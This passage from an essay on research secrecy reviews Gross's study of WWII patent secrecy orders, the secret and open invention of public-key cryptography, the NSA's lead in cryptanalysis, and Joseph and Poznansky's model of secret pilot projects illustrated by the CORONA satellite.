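Comparing how often later patents cited secret and ordinary patents is a misleading way to measure the damage from secrecy, because the reviewers picked out the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received about 1.6 more citations each than patents the reviewers had read and cleared, which in turn received about 0.9 more than patents the reviewers never saw. The average was 4.6. The comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence.

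Gross gets round this problem by using the mass lifting of the orders. Most orders ended at about the same time, so how long an invention stayed secret depended mainly on when its owner had applied for the patent. An application from July 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, and one from June 1945 for about five months. Gross therefore compares early secret patents with late ones, measuring each against other patents from the same year and technical field. The policy works as a natural experiment because the end of the war, which had nothing to do with the merits of any particular invention, determined how long the secrecy lasted.

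Gross searched the records of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 patent applications under secrecy orders. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Because he could not find the remaining orders, his comparison group includes some patents that had been kept secret, which would make any effect of secrecy look smaller than it was.

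His second comparison group is the 13,131 patents that reviewers considered for secrecy and cleared. These were in similar fields and had also caught an examiner's attention. If the war's general effect on military technology, rather than secrecy, explains the pattern in the secret patents, these patents should show it too.

The method could still fail if the standard for secrecy changed during the war. The share of reviewed applications that were made secret rose from around 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If the reviewers had become less selective, the later secret patents would be less important, and the study would understate the harm from long secrecy. If the examiners had instead become more selective about what they sent for review, the later patents would be more important, and the study would overstate the harm. Gross finds no sign of either change in the patents. For example,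 longer patents tend to receive more citations, and the difference in length between secret and other patents stayed about the same throughout the war.

### Fewer later inventions

The clearest results are for patents whose owners had no OSRD contract. The table shows how much longer secret patents took to issue than others in their field, and how their chance of ever being cited changed with the year of application. The standard errors in brackets indicate how far an estimate might be off by chance. If an estimate is smaller than about twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero.

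| Year of application | Extra wait for a secret patent, in years (all owners) | Chance of any later citation, relative to 1940, in percentage points (owners without OSRD contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 (0.2) | Baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 (0.2) | +2.6 (4.1) |
| 1942 | 1.3 (0.1) | +4.8 (3.8) |
| 1943 | 0.8 (0.1) | +8.6 (4.2) |
| 1944 | 0.4 (0.3) | +6.9 (4.4) |
| 1945 | 0.2 (0.3) | +12.9 (4.4) |

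The last column comes from a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, in this case the technical field, the year of application and the year the patent issued. Secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for how other patents did in those years. About 86 percent of all patents received at least one citation, so the relative difference is about 15 percent. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 22 points, so the effect is real but its exact size is uncertain.

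The estimate changes little when Gross controls for patent length, the number of inventors or the owner's prewar record. The pattern does not appear in patents that reviewers had cleared or in owners' citations of their own earlier patents. The latter makes sense because an order could not hide an invention from the company that made it.

However, the loss of follow-on invention appears only in a minority of the inventions under secrecy orders. For all owners together, the gain between 1940 and 1945 is only 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.7. For OSRD contractors, who held some 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents, the gain is slightly negative and could well be zero.

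Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have protected them. If so, they were in much the same position as experts inside the Manhattan Project. But the contractors also tended to be large companies with big laboratories, so sharing may not be the whole explanation.

The lost inventions were mostly ones that would have come soon after the original. Long secrecy reduced citations from patents filed three or four years later, but had little effect on citations from those filed ten or more years later. An invention from 1940 was still secret in 1943 and 1944, so few outsiders could build on it, but inventors found the old work once the orders ended. Gross describes the result as a missing generation of inventions, and finds little evidence that whole lines of research were permanently forgotten.

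The effect is also strongest for a patent's chance of receiving one or two citations, and he could not detect it at higher numbers. Long secrecy seems to have increased the number of minor inventions that led to no later ones, but any effect on the most influential inventions is too uncertain to measure.

Citations are an imperfect measure of follow-on invention. The Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, so the count leaves out any earlier follow-on inventions. Patent examiners chose most of the citations by looking for similar earlier inventions, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier one.

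As a check, Gross looked for words that were new to patent titles during the war and counted how many later titles used them. Among owners without OSRD contracts, new words from secret patents of 1940 had about 60 percent fewer later uses than those from patents that reviewers had cleared. By 1943 and 1944 this gap had disappeared. The sample is small, and the plausible range for the 1940 gap is about 25 to 80 percent, but the word counts don't depend on citations and show an effect in the same direction as the citation results.

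Gross took the idea of tracking new words from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. During and after the First World War, scientists boycotted their colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers, and the paper examined how this loss of contact affected research. By Gross's account, it found that scientists cited less foreign work, that the titles of their papers became less similar, and that they produced less basic science.

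A secrecy order both stopped information from spreading and took away the owner's patent rights, so either could have discouraged later work. The boycott took away no patents, yet research still suffered. This suggests that losing access to other people's results can by itself harm basic science as well as industrial invention.

### Companies that changed direction

The orders also made companies less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. Gross studied patent owners, mostly firms, that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in it during the war. Relative to their pre-war records, firms whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret were 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than firms with almost no secret applications. The gap was 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60, with a standard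 error of about 9 points in each of the three periods.

The drop varied widely among firms. In 1946–50 it was 40 points (standard error 11) for firms without an OSRD contract, while contractors showed no detectable drop. It was 67 points (15) for small firms, which Gross defines as those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, and 22 points (14) for larger ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A big company could move its researchers to another product while it waited, but a small one might have had only one product. Some firms, most often those that had worked in a single field, stopped patenting altogether for a time.

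Most of the effect comes from firms with very high rates of secrecy. Firms with between a quarter and three-quarters of their applications in a field under secrecy orders had a drop of only 9 points relative to the least affected firms, and that could be due to chance. An occasional order probably did not change a firm's plans.

These results are less convincing than the ones on citations because they compare different firms and do not use the shared end date. Firms with a high rate of secrecy were probably doing work of direct military value, and demand for that work fell when the war ended, so some of them might have left the field even without secrecy orders. Gross's figures show no decline among these firms in the late 1930s, which is evidence against a trend that began before the war but does not rule out an effect of peace.

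It is also unclear whether the firms invented less or just patented less. A company that had lost control of one invention through the patent system might well keep the next as a trade secret. Gross thinks reduced research is more likely, because earlier work suggests that large firms would be quicker to switch to trade secrets, but here the small firms reacted more. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Either way, other inventors would have had less published work to build on.

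### Du Pont's catalogue

A company under a secrecy order might be unable to sell its product, since a customer could discover the secret. Vannevar Bush, who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), reported that its contractors feared foreign manufacturers would reach the world market before them.

To test this, Gross searched product catalogues from Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer and the one with the most secrecy orders. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of which came from secret patents.

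| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Other terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

In 1944 and 1946, the secret terms were about 9 points less likely to appear (standard errors of 3 and 4 points). By 1949 the difference was no longer statistically detectable. This looks like a delay of a few years in bringing products to market, and it lasted a little beyond the orders.

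The finding rests on roughly eight entries missing from one company's catalogue. If secret terms had appeared at the same rate as the others, the catalogue would have contained about four of them in 1944 and five in 1946. The finding also comes mainly from terms in other firms' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or resell those firms' inventions. There is too little evidence to say whether Du Pont held back its own inventions. Other manufacturers may also have sold chemicals that did the same job. If so, customers lost less than the owners of the secret patents did.

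### Whether the secrets stayed secret

The orders were meant to keep technology from the enemy, and Gross concludes that they probably worked. He tracked how often new words from wartime patent titles appeared in the full text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words, but then their use jumped and stayed high. In the books, it rose by about 0.4 uses per million words (standard error 0.2), while an average new word appeared about 0.2 times per million. Words from patents that reviewers had cleared showed no similar jump.

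But the end of the orders may not have caused the jump in the use of words from secret patents. "Fission" is one of Gross's examples, and physicists had been using it openly since 1939. People wrote about it much more after August 1945 because of Hiroshima, and would have done so whatever the Patent Office decided. Military classification was also in force during the war and would have kept many of these words out of print even without the orders. The evidence shows that wartime security as a whole kept sensitive technology out of public view, but how much the orders contributed is uncertain. Keeping a technology out of American books also did not always keep it from other governments, as Fuchs's spying shows.

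### What public money did

Gross's study concerns the spread of technology and follow-on invention in the wider economy. He did not measure whether secrecy made the radar laboratories or any other secret programme work faster or slower, so his results provide almost no evidence about how long a programme takes to reach its goal. They also leave out the benefits of the government's enormous research spending.

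Gross and Sampat (2023) study federal research spending during the war in *America, Jump-Started*. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

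They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared those that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, is an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly afterwards, then climbed to ten times their pre-war level by 1960.

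Neither the firms and inventors who had worked for the OSRD nor the inventions that followed directly from its projects account for this growth. New firms started up in the funded counties and others moved in, and private patents increased along with public ones. Federal money continued to help after the war, but Gross and Sampat find that the growth did not depend on it. American invention overall shifted towards electronics and communications, and in the technologies that the OSRD had funded, American patenting grew faster than foreign patenting. This makes it unlikely that the funded counties were only taking work from other parts of the country.

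Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that the OSRD gave too much money to big companies and a handful of universities, and let many contractors keep the patents. He thought this slowed technical progress and concentrated the benefits in a few places. He objected to how the government directed its money, and the same objection would apply to an open programme.

Together, the two studies partly separate the effects of public money from those of secrecy. Inventors who were under secrecy orders but had no OSRD contract produced fewer later inventions the longer their orders lasted. The places where the OSRD spent most had both the money and strict wartime secrecy, and they did very well for decades, so a few years of secrecy did not cancel the benefits of the money. But their lasting growth came after the war, when nearly all the secrecy orders outside atomic energy had ended, so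 their success is weak evidence about a programme that stays secret for decades.

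## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret and again in the open

The history of cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, comes closer than the wartime secrecy orders to testing whether secret or open researchers invent things sooner. The orders show only how hiding an invention affects the people who would have built on it. In the 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and researchers at American universities invented the same methods within a few years of each other. The British kept their work secret, while the Americans published theirs. Public money paid for much of the research on both sides, with the US government's National Science Foundation supporting the Americans, so the main differences were who could see the work and who chose the problems.

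### The problem of sharing keys

Ordinary encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, and the recipient unscrambles it with the same key. The two people therefore have to share a key before they can write to each other, and they can't send it over the line they are trying to protect. A network of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own, and somebody has to deliver, guard and replace them all. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, recalls that managing keys was a headache for the armed forces in the 1960s. He was the first person known to have found a way round the problem.

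In public-key encryption, each recipient has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the public key to a padlock that Bob leaves at post offices. Alice can snap the padlock shut on a box, but only Bob, who keeps the key, can open it.

The best-known public-key system is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Bob picks two prime numbers, p = 3 and q = 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. He picks a public exponent, 3, and publishes it along with 33. To find his private exponent, he multiplies p − 1 by q − 1 to get 20, then looks for a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.

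Alice wants to send the number 4. She raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the power of 7, which gives 27,512,614,111. He divides that by 33, and the remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31. To find the private exponent, she needs the number 20, and the obvious way to get it is to factor 33 into 3 and 11. Factoring a number this small is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover two 300-digit primes from their product.

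### Two inventions

Like his colleagues, Ellis at first thought that secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. He changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories on protecting telephone calls. Its author, whom Ellis could not identify, proposed that the listener add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only the listener could do. The system was impractical, so nobody used it, but it showed Ellis that no shared secret was necessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed he wondered whether the same approach could work for ordinary messages, and within minutes he proved that it could.

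In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his GCHQ report of January 1970, Ellis claimed only that a solution existed in theory. His proof uses three enormous tables of numbers, all of which an enemy may have. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry to the sender. The sender looks up that entry together with the message in the second table and sends back the result. The recipient then looks up the result together with the secret number in the third table and finds the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from what was sent to the message, but such tables would be far too large to build.

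GCHQ then needed nearly four years to find arithmetic that could replace the tables. Ellis admits that his number theory was weak, and some of his colleagues thought the idea was crazy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford, heard about the problem within six weeks of joining the agency. He had the basis of a solution that night, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a special case of RSA in which the sender raises the message to the power of n itself. Alice would raise 4 to the power of 33 instead of 3, and with numbers this small she would happen to get 31 again.

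Cocks's colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson thought of a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Alice and Bob openly agree on a base, say 3, and a divisor, say 17. Alice secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 3⁶ after division by 17, which is 15. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. Alice raises 11 to the power of 6, Bob raises 15 to the power of 7, and both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who has seen the two exchanged remainders has no known practical way to work out the key.

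Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, proposed public-key cryptography in a paper of June 1976 and published their key exchange that November. Ralph Merkle had started working on the problem independently in 1974, as a student at Berkeley. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up Diffie and Hellman's challenge and produced RSA in spring 1977.

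| Step | GCHQ | Open researchers | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public-key idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years |
| Encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly three and a half years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976, long after he thought of it | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months on paper, longer in fact |
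| Public release | December 1997 | As each paper appeared | None |

GCHQ was ahead at all three steps of invention, so secrecy clearly did not prevent the discovery. But GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a workable encryption method, while the open researchers took ten months from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. According to van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, Diffie and Hellman developed their ideas during 1975 and 1976, so a fair figure for the open researchers may be closer to two years.

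The delay at GCHQ looks like the problem Quist described, that nobody can predict who will have the knowledge to take the next step. A number theorist answered the question overnight once he heard it in mathematical terms, but GCHQ had to wait until it hired him. Diffie and Hellman could put the question to every number theorist who read their paper. This is only one comparison, though, and luck could account for a two-year difference.

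The secret inventors got no public credit for 24 years. GCHQ released the papers in 1997, partly because Cocks was due to give a talk on other work and the audience would probably ask whether he had been involved in the early research. Ellis had written his account a decade earlier and died just before its release. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that the British invented the methods in parallel.

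### Doubts in Cheltenham

In August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published the key exchange, Williamson admitted in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) that he had come to doubt the whole theory. He had no proof that his method was secure. He had also found a way to get more bits of key from it than the two sides transmitted, which seemed to him too good to be true. He couldn't find the flaw and wrote that he would be grateful if anyone else could. He knew that outside mathematicians were publishing relevant work on how hard functions are to compute, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand it.

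Neither GCHQ nor the open researchers could prove that their methods were secure, but the open researchers had many more people trying to break theirs. Merkle and Hellman presented another type of public-key system in 1977, which GCHQ had not thought of, and other researchers had broken the basic version by the early 1980s. When two engineers at the satellite company COMSAT published a simpler alternative to RSA, Kochanski, who was developing encryption equipment in Britain, showed in 1980 that it was easy to break. RSA survived years of such attacks, which gave banks and software companies a reason to trust it that an internal GCHQ report could not have provided.

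The open researchers also found more uses for the idea. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. In RSA, Bob can sign a document by applying his private key to it, and anyone can use his public key to check that the signature is his. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in his 1998 article on the GCHQ papers, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, that the British missed this possibility. Signatures later let web browsers check that they had reached the right shop or bank. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, which nominated the GCHQ work for an engineering honour, concedes that internet commerce could hardly have developed without the products built on these ideas. When Ellis met Diffie in 1982, he said "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

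### Why GCHQ did not use it

Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ considered his method very seriously but rejected it as too expensive. The method was meant to save money on distributing keys, but it would have needed special hardware that was still very slow. He thinks the decision was right at the time.

Williamson's calculations partly support Cocks. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He planned to use one bit of key for each bit of message, so even a short text would have tied up the machine for a long time. But 1,600 bits would supply 28 keys for a conventional cipher with 56-bit keys, each of which can encrypt a great deal of text. Modern systems work this way, using a slow public-key method to agree on a short key and a fast conventional cipher to encrypt the message. Williamson also thought that the technology of the time was good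 enough and that the theory was the weak point. Perhaps the cost of computing was less decisive than Cocks remembers, although five minutes on a minicomputer still cost money in 1976.

Slow computers limited the use of public-key cryptography both in secret and in the open. Kochanski recalls that in 1981 RSA was still too slow for many practical purposes, because a single encryption could take a million multiplications or more. CIOL's *Secret coding inventors finally win recognition* likewise attributes the delay in using the British work to insufficient computing power until the 1980s. By 1987 the NSA had the STU-III in production, a secure telephone that used a public-key method to exchange keys. So at least one secret agency adopted public-key cryptography once the hardware was good enough, well before most people had heard of it.

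A lack of demand is a weaker explanation. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government was interested in cryptography then, and he did not foresee the internet. But GCHQ's own customers, the armed forces, had the key-distribution problem that Ellis set out to solve. Banks were also becoming interested, although GCHQ was in no position to sell them anything. In the early 1970s, one bank had asked IBM to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer.

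Secrecy probably had little effect on GCHQ's own decision, but it kept the idea from others who might have decided differently. The agency told only its intelligence allies. According to LinuxSecurity, GCHQ stayed silent for so long partly to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. If Cocks had published in 1973, open researchers would have had RSA about three and a half years earlier. The public probably lost less time than that because computers were not ready, unless an earlier start would have led somebody to build suitable chips sooner.

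### Sixteen years ahead

Outsiders rediscovered public-key encryption fairly quickly, but took much longer to find one of the best ways to attack ordinary ciphers. IBM's work for the bank led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. The NSA gave IBM technical advice. The government published the full method, but IBM did not explain its design choices. Many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read their messages.

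DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round mixes key bits into half of the block and runs the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

Differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM knew about, compares the encryptions of two messages with a known difference. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference stays the same whatever the key is. The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. In the first S-box, if two inputs differ in the pattern 110100, their outputs differ in the pattern 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. If all sixteen output patterns were equally common, each would occur in only 2 pairs. The attacker links likely steps like this across the rounds to predict the final difference. Most pairs of messages will not match the prediction, but with enough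 pairs a few will, and these reveal bits of the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and published the attack in 1990. Coppersmith (1994) later reported in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his IBM colleagues had known the technique by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes in DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons for the design secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack on many ciphers and reduced the American lead over other countries.

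The lead made DES much stronger. The best attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) needs 2⁴⁷ messages, about 140 trillion. The attack is impractical because the attacker must choose these messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them. With random S-boxes, DES would have been very easy to break.

Systems whose designers didn't know the technique were far weaker against it. Biham and Shamir needed only about 128 chosen messages to break FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher. They broke the sixteen-round version of Khafre, a cipher by Merkle, in about an hour on a personal computer. Merkle's Snefru condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and they broke its two-pass version in three minutes by finding different messages with the same fingerprint. Merkle was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, yet around 1990 he was still designing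 systems that could not withstand an attack IBM had known for about fifteen years.

Anyone who knew the attack could in principle have read messages in such ciphers, but there is no public evidence that the NSA did. The attack usually requires chosen messages, which would have made this difficult. The secrecy certainly left users of the weak ciphers worse off, since the designers could have avoided the flaw if they had known about it.

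This is the best example in cryptography of closed work staying far ahead, and it adds to the doubts about Kantrowitz's theory of decay. But very few people outside government and IBM were working on ciphers then, which may explain the length of the lead better than secrecy does.

The lead also had limits. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which can break DES with only about 2⁴³ messages that the attacker doesn't have to choose. DES resists this attack less well, so its designers probably did not know about it. DES was eventually abandoned because its 56-bit key was too short, a weakness that was visible from the start. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in the 1970s that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency had wanted an even shorter key.

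### The NSA and the universities

The NSA was used to having American cryptography largely to itself. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as a private member. He warned that presenting cryptographic research at international conferences might break arms export rules. Merkle and another Stanford student were due to present papers at a conference that October. Hellman gave the talks for them on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could defend a tenured professor more easily than a student. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the risk.

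In 1978 the NSA turned to the secrecy orders that the Patent Office had used in the war. At its request, the office imposed one on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. The inventors protested in public, and the government lifted both orders within months. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing on cryptography would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

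Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion, arguing publicly that unrestricted publication could damage national security. The American Council on Education set up a group of academics and NSA representatives to find a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a member, dissented. Adleman had applied to the National Science Foundation to fund his research, and in 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of it. He objected because he feared that the NSA would control what he could publish, and the foundation funded that part instead.

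These efforts seem to have delayed particular papers by months at most. They may also have discouraged people from entering the field, which would be harder to detect, but open cryptography grew quickly in the 1980s. The NSA could restrict its own employees and ask contractors to stay quiet, but it had no comparable power over professors who had never signed a secrecy agreement.

### What is known of the lead since

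Outsiders can usually measure a secret lead only after they have caught up, so the public record omits anything that only the NSA still knows. The known cases suggest that its lead has shrunk. In 1993 the government published SHA, a standard for fingerprinting messages that the NSA had designed. Two years later it issued a small correction without explaining the flaw. Two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that exploited the flaw in 1998. The NSA had been about three years ahead, compared with sixteen for differential cryptanalysis.

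When DES needed a replacement, the government held an open competition and chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA approved it for top-secret information in 2003. The agency would hardly have done so if it had known of a practical attack and expected other governments to find it too.

Researchers working in secret still produce surprises. In 2012 investigators found that Flame, spyware that newspapers attributed to the United States and Israel, used a Microsoft certificate forged with an unpublished variant of a known attack. A US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 mentioned investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" without describing them. Other leaked documents showed the NSA getting around encryption by weakening products and standards or by stealing keys, which suggests that breaking the mathematics was often too difficult.

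The agencies lost their advantage in number of researchers as cryptography became an ordinary university subject. Any small lead they still have would be easy to hide, because cryptographic theory needs little more than a few good mathematicians, while training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre. Cocks had no time to keep up with all the relevant theory published outside GCHQ, and he learned from a copy of *Scientific American* that others had rediscovered his method. As chief mathematician, he later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where university mathematicians spend half their time on projects directed by GCHQ.

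## The CORONA spy satellite and the case for secrecy

Some of James Ellis's colleagues thought his encryption idea was crazy, but he could work on it in bed at no cost. Most research needs money and equipment, so somebody has to approve it, and an official who approves a crazy idea may have to answer for it later. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that secrecy helps government researchers get past this obstacle. It is probably the best argument that secret agencies produce some inventions because of their secrecy. Its main cases are CORONA, the first American spy satellite, and MKULTRA, in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) searched for a method of mind control.

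### Research without permission

Joseph and Poznansky describe an agency with two people, a researcher who has an idea and a manager who decides whether to build it. Before the manager decides, the agency can run a pilot, a small early test of whether the idea is likely to work.

In an open agency, the researcher needs her manager's approval to run the pilot. The manager takes most of the blame if it turns out to be wasteful, dangerous or immoral, so a doubtful idea may not be worth the risk to him. In a secret agency, she can run the pilot without telling him, and she takes most of the blame if it becomes public. If the pilot fails, she drops the idea. If it works, she shows him the results, and he can use them to decide whether to approve the project.

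"Open" here means open inside the agency. Open and closed agencies may both hide their work from the public, so the argument is mostly about compartmentalisation and only indirectly about classification. Need-to-know rules meant to stop spies also shield researchers from scrutiny by their colleagues.

Joseph and Poznansky show that a researcher may hide things from her manager even if both want the same result and have the same amount to lose. Economists usually expect employees to do this when they and their manager want different things. In the model, whoever authorises a step bears the full political damage from it, and the other person bears only a share. A manager who approves both the pilot and the finished product bears the full damage twice. A researcher who runs the pilot in secret bears the full damage from the pilot but leaves the manager to bear most of the damage from the finished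 product.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, and both people have the same costs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Political cost of the pilot to the person who authorises it | 3 |
| c | Political cost of deploying the product to the person who authorises it | 2 |
| x | Share of each cost that falls on the other person | 0.2 |
| θ | Value that the pilot itself adds to the product | 0 |
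| λ | Chance that the pilot succeeds, meaning that it persuades the manager | 0.35 |
| e₁ | Expected value of the product if the pilot succeeds | 10 |
| e₀ | Expected value of the product before any pilot | 1.55 |

In the open agency, the manager approves the pilot only if

λ > k / (e₁ + θ − c).

The chance of success has to be greater than the cost of the pilot divided by what he gains from a success. In the secret agency, the researcher runs the pilot if

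λ > k / (e₁ + θ − xc).

She subtracts only a share of the deployment cost, so a smaller chance of success is enough for her. The manager must also be unwilling to deploy the product without a pilot, since otherwise the pilot would be unnecessary. Joseph and Poznansky write this condition as e₀ < k, although deploying without a pilot would cost him c. The example meets the condition with either cost, because 1.55 is less than both 3 and 2.

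Open research needs a chance of success above 3 / (10 − 2), or 0.375, while secret research needs one above 3 / (10 − 0.4), or 0.3125. The actual chance is 0.35, so only the secret agency runs the pilot.

The manager's own interests explain why he doesn't stop it. If he approved the pilot openly, he could expect 0.35 × 8 − 3, a loss of 0.2. If the researcher runs it without his knowledge, he bears only a fifth of its cost and can expect 0.35 × 8 − 0.6, a gain of 2.2. If he asked what she was doing, he would have to stop the pilot and would gain nothing. Joseph and Poznansky therefore predict that he won't ask, even if checking on her is free and perfectly reliable.

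The example also shows that the effect can be narrow. With the other numbers unchanged, secrecy makes a difference only if the pilot costs between 2.8 and 3.36. The manager would approve a cheaper pilot openly, and the researcher would give up on a more expensive one even in secret. If deployment had no political cost, secrecy would make no difference, because the two conditions would be identical. The full model also allows the researcher to mind the blame for the pilot less than the manager does, which widens the range.

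A secret pilot also tempts the researcher to lie. Suppose disappointing results put the product's value at 1. The downside of deployment would be 0.4 for the researcher and 2 for the manager, so she would want to go ahead and he would not. If she alone had seen the results, she could exaggerate them. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that the manager needs what they call "unscrupulous patriots", people who care little about controversy during the research but a great deal about the harm a bad product would do to the country. An agency may find it hard to recruit people who will hide a controversial experiment from their manager and then report its results honestly.

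Both agencies in the model belong to the government, so it cannot be used to tell whether a secret agency would be faster than a company. Joseph and Poznansky note that private firms encourage risky spending that a government may treat as waste. A company's manager may therefore approve an unusual pilot project openly. The model gives no reason to expect a secret AI project to try ideas that a rich AI company would refuse. Companies can also be timid, as Szilard found when he tried to borrow graphite, but the model does not explain why.

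### The satellite the Air Force would not build

In the mid-1950s the United States knew little about Soviet missiles and bombers, and its U-2 spy planes were becoming easier to detect and attack. The Air Force had a project called WS-117L to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and Lockheed won the contract to design the satellite. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles then ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval.

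Quarles had reasons to be cautious. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and he preferred reliable, low-risk technology. President Eisenhower's administration wanted to cut non-critical defence spending and was publicly promoting the peaceful use of space. The Air Force classified WS-117L, but it reported the details to Congress, and the engineers could not test anything without their manager's knowledge. In Joseph and Poznansky's terms, this was an open organisation turning down a risky pilot.

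The engineers' side looked for a way round him. Colonel Frederic Oder came up with a plan called Second Story, in which the Air Force would announce that it had cancelled WS-117L and replaced it with a scientific satellite. The spy satellite would secretly continue under the CIA, which few people then associated with technical intelligence. Several people on the project had worked with the agency on the U-2.

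The Air Force was also failing to keep the project quiet. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019), the press called it "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky" in 1957, and the administration wanted to hide it again as well as speed it up. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed that the basic idea worked and made the American delay look dangerous.

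Eisenhower approved CORONA in February 1958, apparently in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. He wanted only a handful of people to know about it. The CIA's director was the only official in the US government who could spend money without producing receipts, so Congress had little chance to interfere.

### Thirteen failures

Richard Bissell of the CIA and Osmond Ritland of the Air Force ran the programme with a small team. They settled matters with "a chat and a handshake" instead of memos, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Coldest Warriors*. The official history, which the magazine quotes, reports that the vague division of responsibilities caused no appreciable trouble in the early years. Between 1963 and 1965, however, it caused friction between the CIA and the Pentagon. Informal management probably saved time while the team was small and had one goal.

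The CORONA satellite had to photograph the Soviet Union on film and eject the film in a capsule. The capsule would fall through the atmosphere and open a parachute, and an aeroplane would catch it in mid-air over the Pacific. By the CIA's count, the first thirteen missions failed.

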